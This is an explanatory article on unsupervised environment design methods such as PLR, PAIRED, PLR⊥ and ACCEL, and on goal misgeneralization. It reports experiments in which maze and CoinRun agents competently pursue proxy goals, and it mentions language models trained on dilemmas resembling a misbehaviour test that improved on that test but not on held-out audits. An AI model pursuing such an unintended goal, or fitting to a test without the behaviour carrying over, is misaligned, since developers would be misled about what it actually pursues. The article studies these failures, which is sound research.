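# Minqi Jiang's unsupervised environment design work and its bearing on robustness and goal misgeneralization

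## What problem was Jiang working on, and what is goal misgeneralization?

Unsupervised environment design (UED) is a family of machine learning methods in which an algorithm chooses the environments an agent trains in and adapts its choices as the agent learns. Minqi Jiang developed several of these methods during a PhD at University College London and Meta AI, which he finished in 2023. He wanted to make agents robust, meaning that they keep working in situations they never met in training. AI safety researchers have since applied the same methods to a different problem, goal misgeneralization, in which an agent still acts competently but pursues the wrong goal.

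Both concerns belong to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. For example, the agent might be a simulated mouse in a maze with a piece of cheese. At each step the mouse observes the maze and moves, and it receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the cheese. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes. Its return is the total discounted reward it collects in one attempt, or episode. Discounting multiplies a reward by a factor γ for every step of delay. With γ = 0.999, reaching the cheese after 100 steps gives a return of about 0.905, and shorter routes give higher returns. Training gradually adjusts the policy to increase the return.

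A level is one specific maze, with the walls, the starting square and the position of the cheese all fixed. Usually a program generates each level from its own number, called a seed, so the supply is practically endless. Suppose that the cheese is always in the upper right corner during training, but can be anywhere in the mazes the mouse faces in deployment. This difference between training and deployment is called a distribution shift.

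Jiang's thesis, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), starts from the fact that developers train most reinforcement learning agents in simulators and then release them into a world with far more variety. Agents easily overfit to the simulated levels, learning habits that work only there. Jiang argues that randomizing the simulator more widely has limited benefit, because someone still has to choose the distribution of levels, and the instructive ones may almost never come up when the space of possible levels is large.

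### Two ways to fail in a new maze

Once the cheese moves, the mouse may bump into walls and wander in circles, or it may run an efficient route to the upper right corner, past the cheese. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call the first a capability generalization failure and the second goal misgeneralization. They built this maze, and their mouse ran to the corner.

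Langosco and colleagues distinguish incompetence from a wrong goal, even though the cheese goes uneaten either way, because an incompetent agent causes accidents, whereas a competent one with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states. An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. The maze agent was always rewarded for reaching the cheese, but "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" earned the same reward in every training level, so nothing in training favoured one over the other. Going to the corner is a proxy goal, an unintended goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour as the true one in most training levels.

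Talk of an agent's "goal" can be slippery, and Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test. Take the path τ that the agent follows in the new environment. Work out how probable τ would be if it came from a goal-seeking policy, averaging over many possible goals, and how probable it would be if it came from a "device", a policy that merely reacts to its surroundings, averaging over many devices. Goal misgeneralization occurs when

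test reward is low, and p(τ | agent) > p(τ | device) on average.

They computed both quantities on a 20-by-20 grid, for paths they had constructed to imitate each kind of failure. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location came from a goal-seeking agent, and 0.07 for a path that imitated lost competence. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. So in the games that follow, they watch what the agent does and propose a goal that would explain it.

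### The coin at the end of the level

Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple platform game. The character starts at the left of the level, dodges obstacles and enemies, and earns 10 points for touching a coin, the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the right end. They then moved the coin to random accessible places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

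Counting coins alone would hide much of this, because an agent moving right often runs into the coin by accident. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent trained the same way collected the coin in 59% of levels, while a script that switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right collected it in 55.5%. The small difference may reflect only the agent's skill at avoiding lava and monsters.

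Even "move right" is a simplification, because the agent's two networks, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that predicts the remaining return, learned different proxies. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's predictions rose near the end wall and barely changed when they removed the coin from view. When they made that wall permeable, the actor walked through it in all 114 episodes in which it got there, leaving the spot that the critic rated highest.

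Langosco and colleagues then varied how often the coin appeared in a random place during training. With random placement in just 2% of levels, the agent pursued the coin far more reliably in the test. More randomization helped further, but it did not eliminate the failure. The randomized levels helped train the agent to pursue the coin because they included distinguishing levels, on which optimal pursuit of the proxy goal can score badly on the true goal. The 100,000 ordinary levels contained no distinguishing levels, although they varied in every other respect.

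*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah, who proposed the term, and others, reports a replication with a similar result. An agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level coped with coins anywhere. In the maze, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear within a small region around the corner and gradually enlarged that region, but the mouse kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large. A plausible reason is that a mouse that heads for the corner loses very little reward when the cheese is two squares away. The 2% figure is therefore specific to CoinRun and to coins that can appear anywhere in the level.

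It is also hard to predict which proxy an agent will learn. In another maze, the mouse was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. It followed colour rather than shape because of the network and the training algorithm, not the reward.

These experiments used small networks in small games, and the concern has since moved to language models. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that training Anthropic's models on dilemmas resembling a misbehaviour test improved their results on that test but not on held-out audits, though the gains from other kinds of training did carry over. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) still listed anticipating how training will shape a model's alignment among the reasons for Anthropic's interpretability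 work.

### The environment as opponent

Jiang came to generalization from the capability side. He started with Procgen, a suite of 16 video-game-like environments, including CoinRun, that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues built at OpenAI to measure overfitting and described in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). An agent trains on a limited set of levels and is then tested on the generator's full range. Cobbe and colleagues found strong overfitting to small training sets in almost every game, and agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. Oddly, adding levels past a certain point also raised the agents' scores on the training levels themselves. Cobbe and colleagues attributed this to an implicit curriculum, in which a large enough pool contains easier levels that prepare the agent for harder ones.

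If an agent can learn from a mix of levels, it might learn more when they come in a particular order. In a 2022 interview on Imbue's podcast, *Minqi Jiang, UCL*, Jiang recalled that reading the Procgen paper led him to think about ordering and to ask, "what if we just thought about the environment as your opponent?" Training a single agent would then become a two-player game in which one player sets the challenges.

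*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2021) proposed a modest version of that opponent. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) only chooses which of the generator's levels the agent plays next, whereas in PAIRED, an earlier method by Michael Dennis and others, a second network builds the levels. The only access PLR needs is the ability to reload a level from its seed.

For each episode, PLR randomly either serves a new level or replays an old one. With a fixed training set, the probability of a replay equals the share of levels the agent has already seen. If the agent has seen 50 of 200 levels, that probability is 25%, and once it has seen them all, every episode is a replay. PLR samples new levels uniformly from those the agent hasn't seen.

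After the episode, PLR gives the level a score for how much the agent might still learn there. The score comes from the critic's errors. At step t, the critic predicts a future return V(sₜ) from the current state sₜ; one step later there is a reward rₜ and a fresh prediction, and the mismatch is the temporal-difference error

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

PLR sums these errors from each step to the end of the episode, with later errors counting for less, takes the absolute value, and averages over the T steps:

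score = (1/T) Σₜ | Σₖ≥ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ |

λ is a second discount factor, between 0 and 1, that sets how quickly the weight on later errors shrinks. The absolute value keeps positive and negative errors from cancelling out. The quantity is called "value loss" because it equals the critic's average absolute error in the training algorithm that Jiang and colleagues used.

The critic correctly predicts that the mouse will get the cheese in mazes it always solves and fail in mazes far beyond its ability. The critic's errors are concentrated in between, on mazes the mouse solves only some of the time. Jiang and colleagues conjectured that replaying levels with large prediction errors would keep an agent training at the edge of its ability, without anyone having to grade levels by difficulty.

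PLR turns scores into probabilities by ranking all the levels seen so far and giving each a weight of (1/rank)^(1/β). Because it uses ranks, the size of the scores, which varies from game to game, doesn't affect the weights. The main Procgen runs used a β of 0.1, so the exponent is 10 and the second-ranked level gets 1/1,024 of the weight of the first. This is close to always replaying the top level, although Jiang and colleagues report that a strictly greedy rule tended to do worse.

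Scores also go out of date. A level's score describes the policy that last played it, and the policy has changed since. PLR therefore mixes in a staleness term, which picks levels in proportion to the number of episodes since their last visit; a level untouched for 300 episodes is three times as likely to come up as one untouched for 100. The full replay rule is

probability of a level = (1 − ρ) × its score-based probability + ρ × its staleness-based probability,

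with ρ = 0.1 on Procgen. Jiang and colleagues saw gains only when both parts were present. With so steep a ranking that makes sense, since without the staleness term most levels would hardly ever get a new score.

### What the Procgen scores measure

Jiang and colleagues tested PLR on all 16 games at the easy setting, with 200 training levels and 25 million steps per game, against an agent that drew its levels uniformly. Test returns rose significantly on 10 games, and the average across all 16 rose by 28%. UCB-DrAC, the leading rival, addresses a different part of the problem by altering the images the agent sees. It gained about 30% alone and 76% combined with PLR. The 76% average overstates the gain on a typical game, because about two thirds of it comes from BigFish and Dodgeball, where the uniform baseline scored very low.

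MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds whose levels have known difficulty grades, provides better evidence for the curriculum itself. PLR had no access to the grades, but in the runs Jiang and colleagues inspected, it shifted towards harder levels as training went on. In one hard maze task, PLR with 6,000 training levels beat uniform sampling from the full set of roughly 4 billion.

This is solid evidence of capability, but it doesn't show what goal the agents had learned. In the original CoinRun game, which *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced, the coin is always at the far right, in both training and held-out levels. PLR scored 8.8 on the held-out levels, against 8.6 for uniform sampling. A coin is worth 10 points and nothing else scores, so the PLR agents got the coin in 88% of the test levels. An agent that seeks coins could earn 8.8, but so could one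 that runs right regardless of where the coin is.

The same holds for any test whose levels come from the training generator. A proxy goal that leads to reward in nearly all of the generator's levels will usually lead to reward in the test too. If it often failed in the test, it would often have failed in training, and training would have discouraged it. Langosco and colleagues got their result only by changing the generator between training and test.

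PLR cannot fix this if the generator makes no distinguishing levels, because it has none to replay. If the generator makes a few, prioritization might matter a great deal. A critic that predicts a reward at the end wall will be badly wrong when the coin is somewhere else, and PLR prioritizes levels with such errors. In 2025, Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and others studied whether a curriculum can find rare distinguishing levels and replay them often enough to change the agent's goal. They measured a level's worth by regret, the gap between the best achievable return on the level and the agent's own.

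## How do PAIRED, PLR⊥ and ACCEL work, and what do they guarantee?

PAIRED, PLR⊥ and ACCEL all steer training towards levels where the agent's regret is high. PAIRED trains a network to build such levels, PLR⊥ searches for them among random ones, and ACCEL also edits the levels it has found. All three have much the same guarantee that, if training reaches the right kind of equilibrium, no other policy has a smaller worst-case regret than the agent's.

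Formally, if U(π, θ) is the average return of policy π on level θ, regret is

Regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of U(π′, θ) − U(π, θ).

A policy's worst-case regret is its regret on the level where this gap is largest. A minimax regret policy makes that largest gap as small as possible:

π* = argmin over π of [ max over θ of Regret(π, θ) ].

Leonard Savage proposed this criterion in 1951 for decisions where nobody knows how likely each situation is. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) applied it to the choice of training levels and gave UED its name.

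### Why regret and not the lowest return

A simpler adversary would choose the levels on which the agent's return is lowest. Suppose it can choose between two mazes. In the first, walls seal off the cheese, so every policy gets a return of 0. In the second, the best possible return is 1 and the agent gets 0.4. This adversary picks the sealed maze, where the agent can learn nothing. An adversary that maximizes regret picks the solvable maze, because regret is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 there and 0 − 0 = 0 in the sealed one.

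Dennis and colleagues saw the same thing with a simulated hopping robot whose adversary could push on its joints. They raised the adversary's strength over 300 rounds of training until it matched the robot's. From then on, the return-minimizing adversary held the robot's reward at zero, while the regret-based one kept the task feasible.

Domain randomization (DR), which trains on levels drawn from a fixed distribution, avoids this trap but rewards a good average, which can hide a failure. One of their examples has five levels and six policies. The first policy scores 75 on every level. Each of the others scores 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one, which is different for each policy. The first policy averages 75 and the others 80, so a uniform average favours a policy that fails somewhere. However, the first policy's largest regret is 25, compared with 100 for the others.

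Dennis and colleagues also proved a more general result, that a minimax regret policy succeeds on every solvable level if three conditions hold. Every outcome must be either a success or a failure, the gap between the worst success and the best failure must be wider than the spread of scores within either group, and some policy must succeed on every solvable level. Failing on a single solvable level would then give a policy more regret than the successful policy ever incurs.

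Those conditions are demanding, and the mazes in the same paper don't meet them. The reward for success is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed), so successful runs score between 0.1 and almost 1, and the slowest success scores only 0.1 more than failure. An agent that gave up on a maze whose shortest route takes all the allowed time would have a regret of only 0.1.

### PAIRED's three players

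Calculating regret exactly requires the best possible return on each level, which is usually unknown. PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) estimates that return with a second agent, called the antagonist. The antagonist learns on the same levels as the protagonist, which is the agent the developers want to train. A third network, the level generator, builds the levels.

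In the maze experiments, the generator places the agent, the goal and then up to 50 walls, one at a time. The protagonist and antagonist each play the finished maze several times. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. The generator learns to increase this estimate. In the basic algorithm, the antagonist also learns to increase it, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

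The generator gets no reward for a sealed maze, because both agents score 0. Its reward is highest for the easiest mazes that the protagonist fails. With a limit of 250 steps, an antagonist that reaches the goal in 25 steps scores 0.91, and one that takes 200 steps scores 0.28. If the protagonist fails both mazes, the short one yields over three times as much regret. Once the protagonist can solve short mazes, the generator has to find harder ones, which creates a curriculum.

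The guarantee holds at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The generator and the antagonist share a payoff, so Dennis and colleagues treat them as one player. The protagonist loses whatever that player gains, so this is a two-player zero-sum game. In such a game, each side's equilibrium strategy does best against the opponent's strongest reply. The strongest reply to a protagonist's policy is the level where that policy's regret is largest, together with an antagonist that plays the level perfectly. The protagonist's equilibrium policy therefore has the smallest possible worst-case regret.

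This proof needs more than an ordinary Nash equilibrium, because the generator and antagonist must also be unable to gain by changing together. Suppose the protagonist and antagonist both solve every easy maze perfectly, but neither can solve a certain hard one. The generator gains nothing by switching to the hard maze, since both would score 0 there, and the antagonist has no incentive to learn it, since the generator never builds it. No player can gain by changing alone, yet the protagonist still has high regret on the hard maze.

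Without the extra assumption, Dennis and colleagues could prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which guarantees little if the antagonist is weak. They also tried two variants that gave the antagonist's role to whichever agent was doing best, so that the antagonist could not coordinate with the generator. Both variants did worse than the original.

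In tests on unfamiliar mazes, PAIRED solved a labyrinth in 40% of trials and a harder maze in 18%. Training against a return-minimizing adversary gave 10% and 0%, and DR solved neither. However, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues reported in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) that the DR baseline had a budget of 25 walls per maze while PAIRED had 50, and that PAIRED did worse than DR when both had 50.

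### Two teachers and a bound

Jiang and colleagues then described PAIRED and PLR as two cases of one scheme, Dual Curriculum Design. One teacher generates levels, and a second, the curator, selects earlier levels to replay. The table lists the main combinations, including three explained below.

| Method | Source of new levels | Replays selected levels? | Levels that update the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
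| DR | Random | No | All |
| PAIRED | Trained generator | No | All |
| PLR | Random | Yes | All |
| PLR⊥ | Random | Yes | Replayed only |
| REPAIRED | Trained generator | Yes | Replayed only |
| ACCEL | Random, plus edits | Yes | Replayed only |

Ordinary PLR trains on a mixture of selected and random levels. Let p be the probability that an episode uses a level chosen for maximum regret, so that 1 − p is the probability of a random one, and let returns lie between B⁻ and B⁺. Jiang and colleagues proved that, at a Nash equilibrium, the agent's worst-case regret exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most

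2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p).

In words, the excess is at most twice the range of returns, multiplied by the share of random levels. (The paper's discussion of this result switches to using p for the random share.)

The factor of 2 comes from comparing two policies. At equilibrium, the agent's policy is the best one for the mixture of random and regret-chosen levels. Replacing the random levels with regret-chosen ones changes any policy's average return by at most (B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p). That change could lower the agent's average by that much and raise a competing policy's by the same amount.

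For returns between 0 and 1, the bound on regret at p = 0.5 is 1, which regret can't exceed anyway. At p = 0.95 the bound is 0.1, which is a meaningful limit. Jiang and colleagues replayed levels half the time in their experiments, so the bound guarantees nothing about the ordinary PLR agents they trained.

Including random levels in training can favour a policy whose worst-case regret is higher than necessary. Jiang and colleagues constructed an environment with many ordinary levels and two special ones, on which the best possible score is 1. When p = 0.5, one policy averages 0.5 on each special level and 0 on the ordinary ones, and its worst-case regret of 0.5 is the lowest achievable. Another policy scores slightly more than 0.25 on every level. If half the training levels are special and half are ordinary, the first policy averages about 0.25 and the second slightly more. Training therefore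 favours the second, although its regret on the special levels is almost 0.75.

### PLR⊥ learns from less data

The bound shrinks to zero if the agent never learns from random levels. PLR still has to try random levels to discover which are worth replaying, so PLR⊥, also called Robust PLR, has the agent play each new level and scores it without updating the policy. If the score is high enough, the level goes into a buffer, which held 4,000 mazes or 8,000 racing tracks in the experiments. The agent learns only from episodes on levels replayed from the buffer.

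All the training data then come from levels chosen by regret, and at a Nash equilibrium the agent has a minimax regret policy. But if half the episodes are replays, the agent learns from only that half. Jiang and colleagues call the change counterintuitive because training on less data gives a stronger guarantee. They also point out that training isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

The proof assumes that the curator knows the true regret. The value loss in the original PLR counts the critic's errors in both directions and doesn't generally correspond to regret, so Jiang and colleagues replaced it with two estimates. Positive value loss keeps only the errors in which things went better than the critic predicted:

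(1/T) Σₜ max( Σₖ≥ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ , 0 ).

If the mouse usually fails in a maze but sometimes reaches the cheese, each success is a positive surprise and raises the score. This estimate depends heavily on the current policy, because it compares the critic's predictions with what that policy happens to achieve. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) reduces the dependence by using the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level, R_max:

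(1/T) Σₜ ( R_max − V(sₜ) ).

If the agent once scored 0.9 in a maze and the critic now predicts 0.3 at every step, the estimated regret is 0.6. Both formulas can give 0 for a solvable maze if the agent has never solved it and the critic predicts failure.

REPAIRED (Replay-Enhanced PAIRED) replaces PLR⊥'s random level generator with PAIRED's trained one. The protagonist and antagonist each have their own buffer and learn only from replayed levels. Both teachers now maximize regret, so in theory the result is again a minimax regret policy at equilibrium.

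### Mazes and racing tracks

The 2021 and 2022 experiments with these methods used small networks in simple simulators. Their results are historical, useful for comparing the methods and seeing how closely practice matched the theory.

In the 2021 maze tests, Jiang and colleagues trained agents on 15-by-15 grids with up to 25 walls. Each agent saw only the 7-by-7 area in front of it. After 250 million steps, they tested 10 runs of each method on eight kinds of maze that the agents had not trained on, including spirals and mazes full of dead ends. Scores range from 0 to 1, and faster solutions score higher.

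| Method | Mean maze score | Mean Formula 1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Return-minimizing adversary | 0.0 | – |
| PAIRED | 0.2 | 19 |
| DR | 0.4 | 341 |
| REPAIRED | 0.4 | 293 |
| PLR | 0.5 | 408 |
| PLR⊥ | 0.6 | 534 |

PLR⊥'s lead over PLR in the mazes was within the margin of error at 250 million steps. It became statistically significant when both had made the same number of policy updates. By then, PLR⊥ had played 500 million steps and reached 0.7. The results also depended on the wall budget. With 50 walls and 500 million steps, DR and all the replay methods solved most of the test mazes almost perfectly. Selecting among random mazes added little because mazes with that many walls were already complex enough to teach the agent what it needed.

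PLR⊥ won more clearly in the racing tests. Agents trained on random closed tracks, each defined by up to 12 points, then drove on replicas of 20 Formula 1 circuits too intricate to describe with 12 points. They could score up to 1,000 for covering a whole track, minus a small time penalty. PLR⊥ beat PLR by an average of 126 with half as many policy updates. It also had higher minimum scores on many circuits, and the theory is more closely related to minimum scores than to averages.

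In this setting, PAIRED's generator found tracks that exploited the differences between the two agents, and the protagonist got steadily worse until it could no longer drive even the game's original, simpler tracks. Meanwhile, the generated tracks became less complex. PAIRED's guarantee applies only at equilibrium, so it is little help when training moves away from good policies. REPAIRED recovered much of the loss but still scored below DR.

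### ACCEL edits levels that already work

Good levels are rare in a large design space, and PLR⊥ finds them only by chance and can't build on the ones it has found. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) addressed these problems with ACCEL, short for Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels.

ACCEL adds one step to PLR⊥. After the agent has trained on a replayed level, ACCEL makes a few random changes to it, such as adding or removing walls or moving the goal. The agent plays the edited level without learning from it, and ACCEL stores the level if its positive value loss is high. The method relies on similar levels having similar regret, so that one useful level leads to others. Even if training starts with empty rooms, small edits can accumulate into complex mazes.

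Parker-Holder and colleagues followed one maze through 63 generations of edits and tested four successive snapshots of the agent on it. All four could solve the 27th generation, but only the last two got a high return on the 63rd. ACCEL keeps PLR⊥'s equilibrium guarantee because the agent still learns only from replayed levels.

Across 12 kinds of test maze, ACCEL solved 90% on average, PLR⊥ 71% and DR 62%. In a larger maze of 51 by 51 squares, ACCEL succeeded 53% of the time and PLR⊥ 25%, while the other methods failed. At 101 by 101, ACCEL's success rate fell to 8%. The gains seem to come from the editing, since replacing the edits with an equal number of extra random levels in a shorter experiment cut the average from 79% to 58%.

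Parker-Holder and colleagues also used BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot that has to cross stumps, pits, stairs and rough ground. On its standard hard course, where 300 points counts as solving it, ACCEL averaged 236 and PLR⊥ 83. An identical agent trained only on that course for a billion steps scored 239, so ACCEL did almost as well there despite its broader training. Starting with easy terrain was important for this robot, but in the mazes ACCEL did about as well when it started with random levels.

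ACCEL and PLR⊥ rarely succeeded on the hardest terrains. POET, an evolutionary method from 2019, develops terrains alongside a population of specialist walkers. On new terrains that were extreme by POET's standards, ACCEL succeeded 12% of the time and PLR⊥ 1%. Parker-Holder and colleagues then recreated the settings of six terrains that POET's walkers had solved. ACCEL's average success rate was 3% or less on five of them and 12% on the sixth.

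The comparison puts ACCEL at a disadvantage because its single generalist agent faced a new random version of the terrain at every attempt, whereas each POET specialist had mastered one fixed version. ACCEL also used less than 0.5% of POET's training steps. Even so, these near-zero scores show that an agent can far outperform competing agents on average and still fail almost completely on some of the levels that matter most for worst-case regret.

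### Current use

In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) applied PLR⊥ and ACCEL to pairs of a level and an instruction, such as "go to a ball, then to a red square". Only 2.7% of random pairs were solvable. DR learned to solve almost none of them, while both regret-based methods did far better. When the researchers matched instructions to the objects in each level, 83.4% of pairs became solvable and DR caught up. Much of the regret-based methods' advantage had come from filtering out impossible problems, which a worst-case-return objective does not do.

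Other researchers are changing the components. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, introduce a new generator and a new regret estimate, which together beat existing methods, especially in larger environments. Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, use synthetic data to reduce the number of interactions between teacher and student. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) replaces regret estimates with a "learnability" score, which favours levels that the agent solves only some of the time.

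## When do the robustness guarantees fail?

In theory, PAIRED, PLR⊥ and ACCEL produce a minimax regret policy if training reaches the right equilibrium, the teacher uses the true regret, and the possible levels include the situations the agent will meet. None of these conditions is certain in practice. Even when all three hold, the policy can perform poorly on levels other than the worst case, or be badly suited to how often different situations occur in deployment.

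### Training may never settle

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, but players who learn by trial and error may not find one. If two people play rock-paper-scissors and each always switches to the move that beats the other's last one, they cycle through the moves and never reach the equilibrium, which is to play at random. A teacher and an agent can cycle in the same way, and the proofs of the robustness guarantee don't rule this out.

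The agent may also become worse at learning. *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, 2026) followed PLR agents through two billion steps in Kinetix, a collection of generated physics tasks in three sizes. The network's weights kept growing, and on the largest tasks the critic, which PLR's scores depend on, got worse at ranking situations by the return they led to. On those tasks, PLR kept prioritizing levels that the agent rarely solved and learned little from.

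Obando-Ceron and colleagues then capped the size of the weights and had the critic predict a distribution over returns instead of a single number. Agents improved under PLR, ACCEL and even DR, with no change to how these methods chose levels. In a longer run of five billion steps on the smallest tasks, the ordinary agent's return declined after two billion steps, while the stabilized agent's kept rising. The researchers tested only one environment and one learning algorithm, and they don't claim to have found the cause of the decline. Stable learning also doesn't imply convergence, since an agent can keep improving without approaching a minimax regret policy.

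### Levels the designer left out

Worst-case regret is the agent's highest regret on any level that the designer's parameters can express. If a racing simulator has parameters for the shape of the track but none for ice, the guarantee covers every track shape but no icy roads. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that nobody should expect robust agents from their methods if the parameters don't match the target domain well enough, and that choosing suitable parameters can be hard. In his thesis, Jiang added that researchers had so far shown UED's robustness gains only in simulation, and that the real world may behave in ways that no setting of the simulator reproduces.

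One response is to enlarge the set of levels. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, a language model writes each level as a program, which can change the game's rules as well as its layout. In Craftax, a game of survival and combat, this approach raised the average return by 17% over the strongest rival method. Its agents also won some late-game fights that agents trained with earlier methods never won. But a larger set of levels is harder to search for the worst case. The approach also devotes 20% of training to the unmodified target game to prevent a distribution shift, which requires developers to have the target environment available.

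### Estimated regret can favour the wrong levels

Jiang warned that positive value loss and MaxMC, the two standard estimates of regret, probably understate it, because the agent's past performance is a poor guide to what an optimal agent could do.

In *No Regrets* (2024), Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues reported a more serious problem in JaxNav, a simulator in which a robot finds its way around obstacles using laser range readings. They collected 2,500 levels on which a PLR-trained agent's success rate ranged evenly from 0 to 1. If a level is solvable and only success counts, true regret falls as the success rate rises. But the two regret estimates, MaxMC and positive value loss, tended to rise with the success rate, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.51. The agent was therefore spending much of its training on levels it had already mastered. They suspect this happens because the critic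 struggles to predict returns when the robot sees so little of its surroundings.

They propose scoring levels by learnability,

p(1 − p),

where p is the agent's success rate on the level. The score is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds 90% of the time, and 0 when it always or never succeeds. Their method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), typically tries 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores, and trains on an equal mix of these and fresh random levels before repeating the search.

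To test robustness, Rutherford and colleagues ran each agent on 10,000 random solvable levels, then reran it on the levels where it did worst so that bad luck would not count against it. On these worst levels, SFL beat DR, PLR and ACCEL in both JaxNav and the standard mazes. In single-robot JaxNav, the only method that matched SFL was an "oracle" restricted to levels known to be solvable, which chose those with the lowest success rates. This approximates choosing levels by true regret, which suggests that regret is a good objective and that the problem is how the other methods estimate it. However, the same rule did poorly when the pool included unsolvable levels, because their success rate of 0 looks like maximum regret.

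SFL applies only to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure, and the minimax regret theorem doesn't cover it. It also ignores levels the agent never solves, even though regret is highest on the ones that can be solved.

Mead and colleagues went back to estimating regret. They point out that positive value loss rewards levels where the agent does better than the critic expected, whereas hard levels tend to produce disappointments. Their estimate, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), measures the disappointments. For a stretch of n steps, let Rₖ be the discounted reward collected in the first k steps plus the critic's discounted prediction for the rest of the episode. The estimate for that stretch is

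max(R₀, R₁, …, Rₙ) − Rₙ.

Suppose the critic predicts 0.9 when the mouse is near the cheese, but the mouse then wanders to a spot where the critic predicts 0.3. Ignoring discounting, the estimated regret is 0.6. MNA averages this estimate over stretches of different lengths and over every starting point in the episode.

Mead and colleagues tested MNA in mazes that contain a key and a locked door. In most random mazes the agent can ignore both, but in a few the door blocks the way to the goal. On test mazes that required the key, PLR did extremely poorly with either of the old estimates, and SFL did poorly too. PLR with MNA did much better. Combining MNA with a generator that builds the maze piece by piece as the agent explores it gave the best results, but took about four times as long to train. SFL may have struggled because learnability depends only on how an episode ends.

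Therefore, no score has performed best everywhere. MNA depends on the critic's predictions, as do the estimates it replaces. To avoid favouring impossible mazes, it also gives a score of 0 to any level the agent has never solved, so, like SFL, it can't prioritise solvable levels that the agent has yet to solve.

### Regret that no training can remove

Perfect knowledge of regret would create a different problem. In a T-maze, a corridor splits left and right, and the agent has to choose a side without seeing where the goal is. It gets +1 for choosing correctly and −1 for choosing wrongly. A policy that always goes left has no regret when the goal is on the left, but a regret of 2 when it is on the right. The agent minimizes its worst-case regret by choosing each side with equal probability. It then averages 0 on both versions of the maze, while the best policy for each version gets 1. Its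 regret is therefore 1 on each version, and no amount of training can reduce it.

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024), which Jiang co-wrote, adds some ordinary mazes where the agent gets a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Regret on these mazes can't exceed 0.9, so a teacher that maximizes regret will always pick the T-mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn, even if it has learned nothing about the ordinary ones. An agent that guesses in T-mazes and fails every ordinary maze still has a minimax regret policy, because its largest regret is 1 and no policy can lower that maximum. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

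"Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design" shows that PLR⊥ can fail even when it is given the true regret. In one test, it trained almost exclusively on T-mazes, and the agent did badly in ordinary mazes. In another, the agent had to pull the one correct lever out of 64, for a reward of +1 if right and −1 if wrong. The answer was visible on some levels and hidden on others, where the rewards were ten times larger. Regret can't exceed 2 when the answer is visible, but a random guess has an average regret of almost 20 when it is hidden. PLR⊥ therefore trained almost entirely on levels with hidden answers, and the agent failed even when the correct lever was visible.

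Their remedy, ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions), trains in stages. The first stage is ordinary PLR⊥. In the next, the teacher may not use levels that look the same to the agent as those from the first stage, which excludes the T-mazes and leaves the ordinary mazes as the levels with the highest regret. ReMiDi updates the policy only in situations that could not have arisen in earlier stages, to preserve what the agent has already learned. Beukman and colleagues proved that, if each stage reaches equilibrium, the overall worst-case regret stays at its minimum and the worst-case regret on the remaining levels never increases. In the lever game, ReMiDi's agent guessed hidden answers as well as PLR⊥'s did and was perfect when it could see them.

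ReMiDi requires checking whether a situation could have arisen on an earlier level, which is easy in these small games but may be impractical elsewhere. Beukman and colleagues also designed their tests to cause stagnation, and they say it has not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. One reason is that the usual estimates of regret are too inaccurate to reliably lead the teacher to the levels that cause it. Better estimates could therefore make stagnation more common.

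### Training on the wrong odds

Jiang's main criticism of UED is that a curriculum may teach the agent the wrong odds for facts it can't observe and has to bet on. The curriculum changes how often different conditions come up in training, which Jiang calls curriculum-induced covariate shift. He and others first described it in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022), and his thesis develops it in a chapter called "Aligning Curricula".

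Suppose a self-driving car trains on roads with patches of ice that are hard to spot. Ice is rare on real roads, but a curriculum might include many icy roads because they are difficult. The car could then learn to drive as if ice were common, and go very slowly in good weather.

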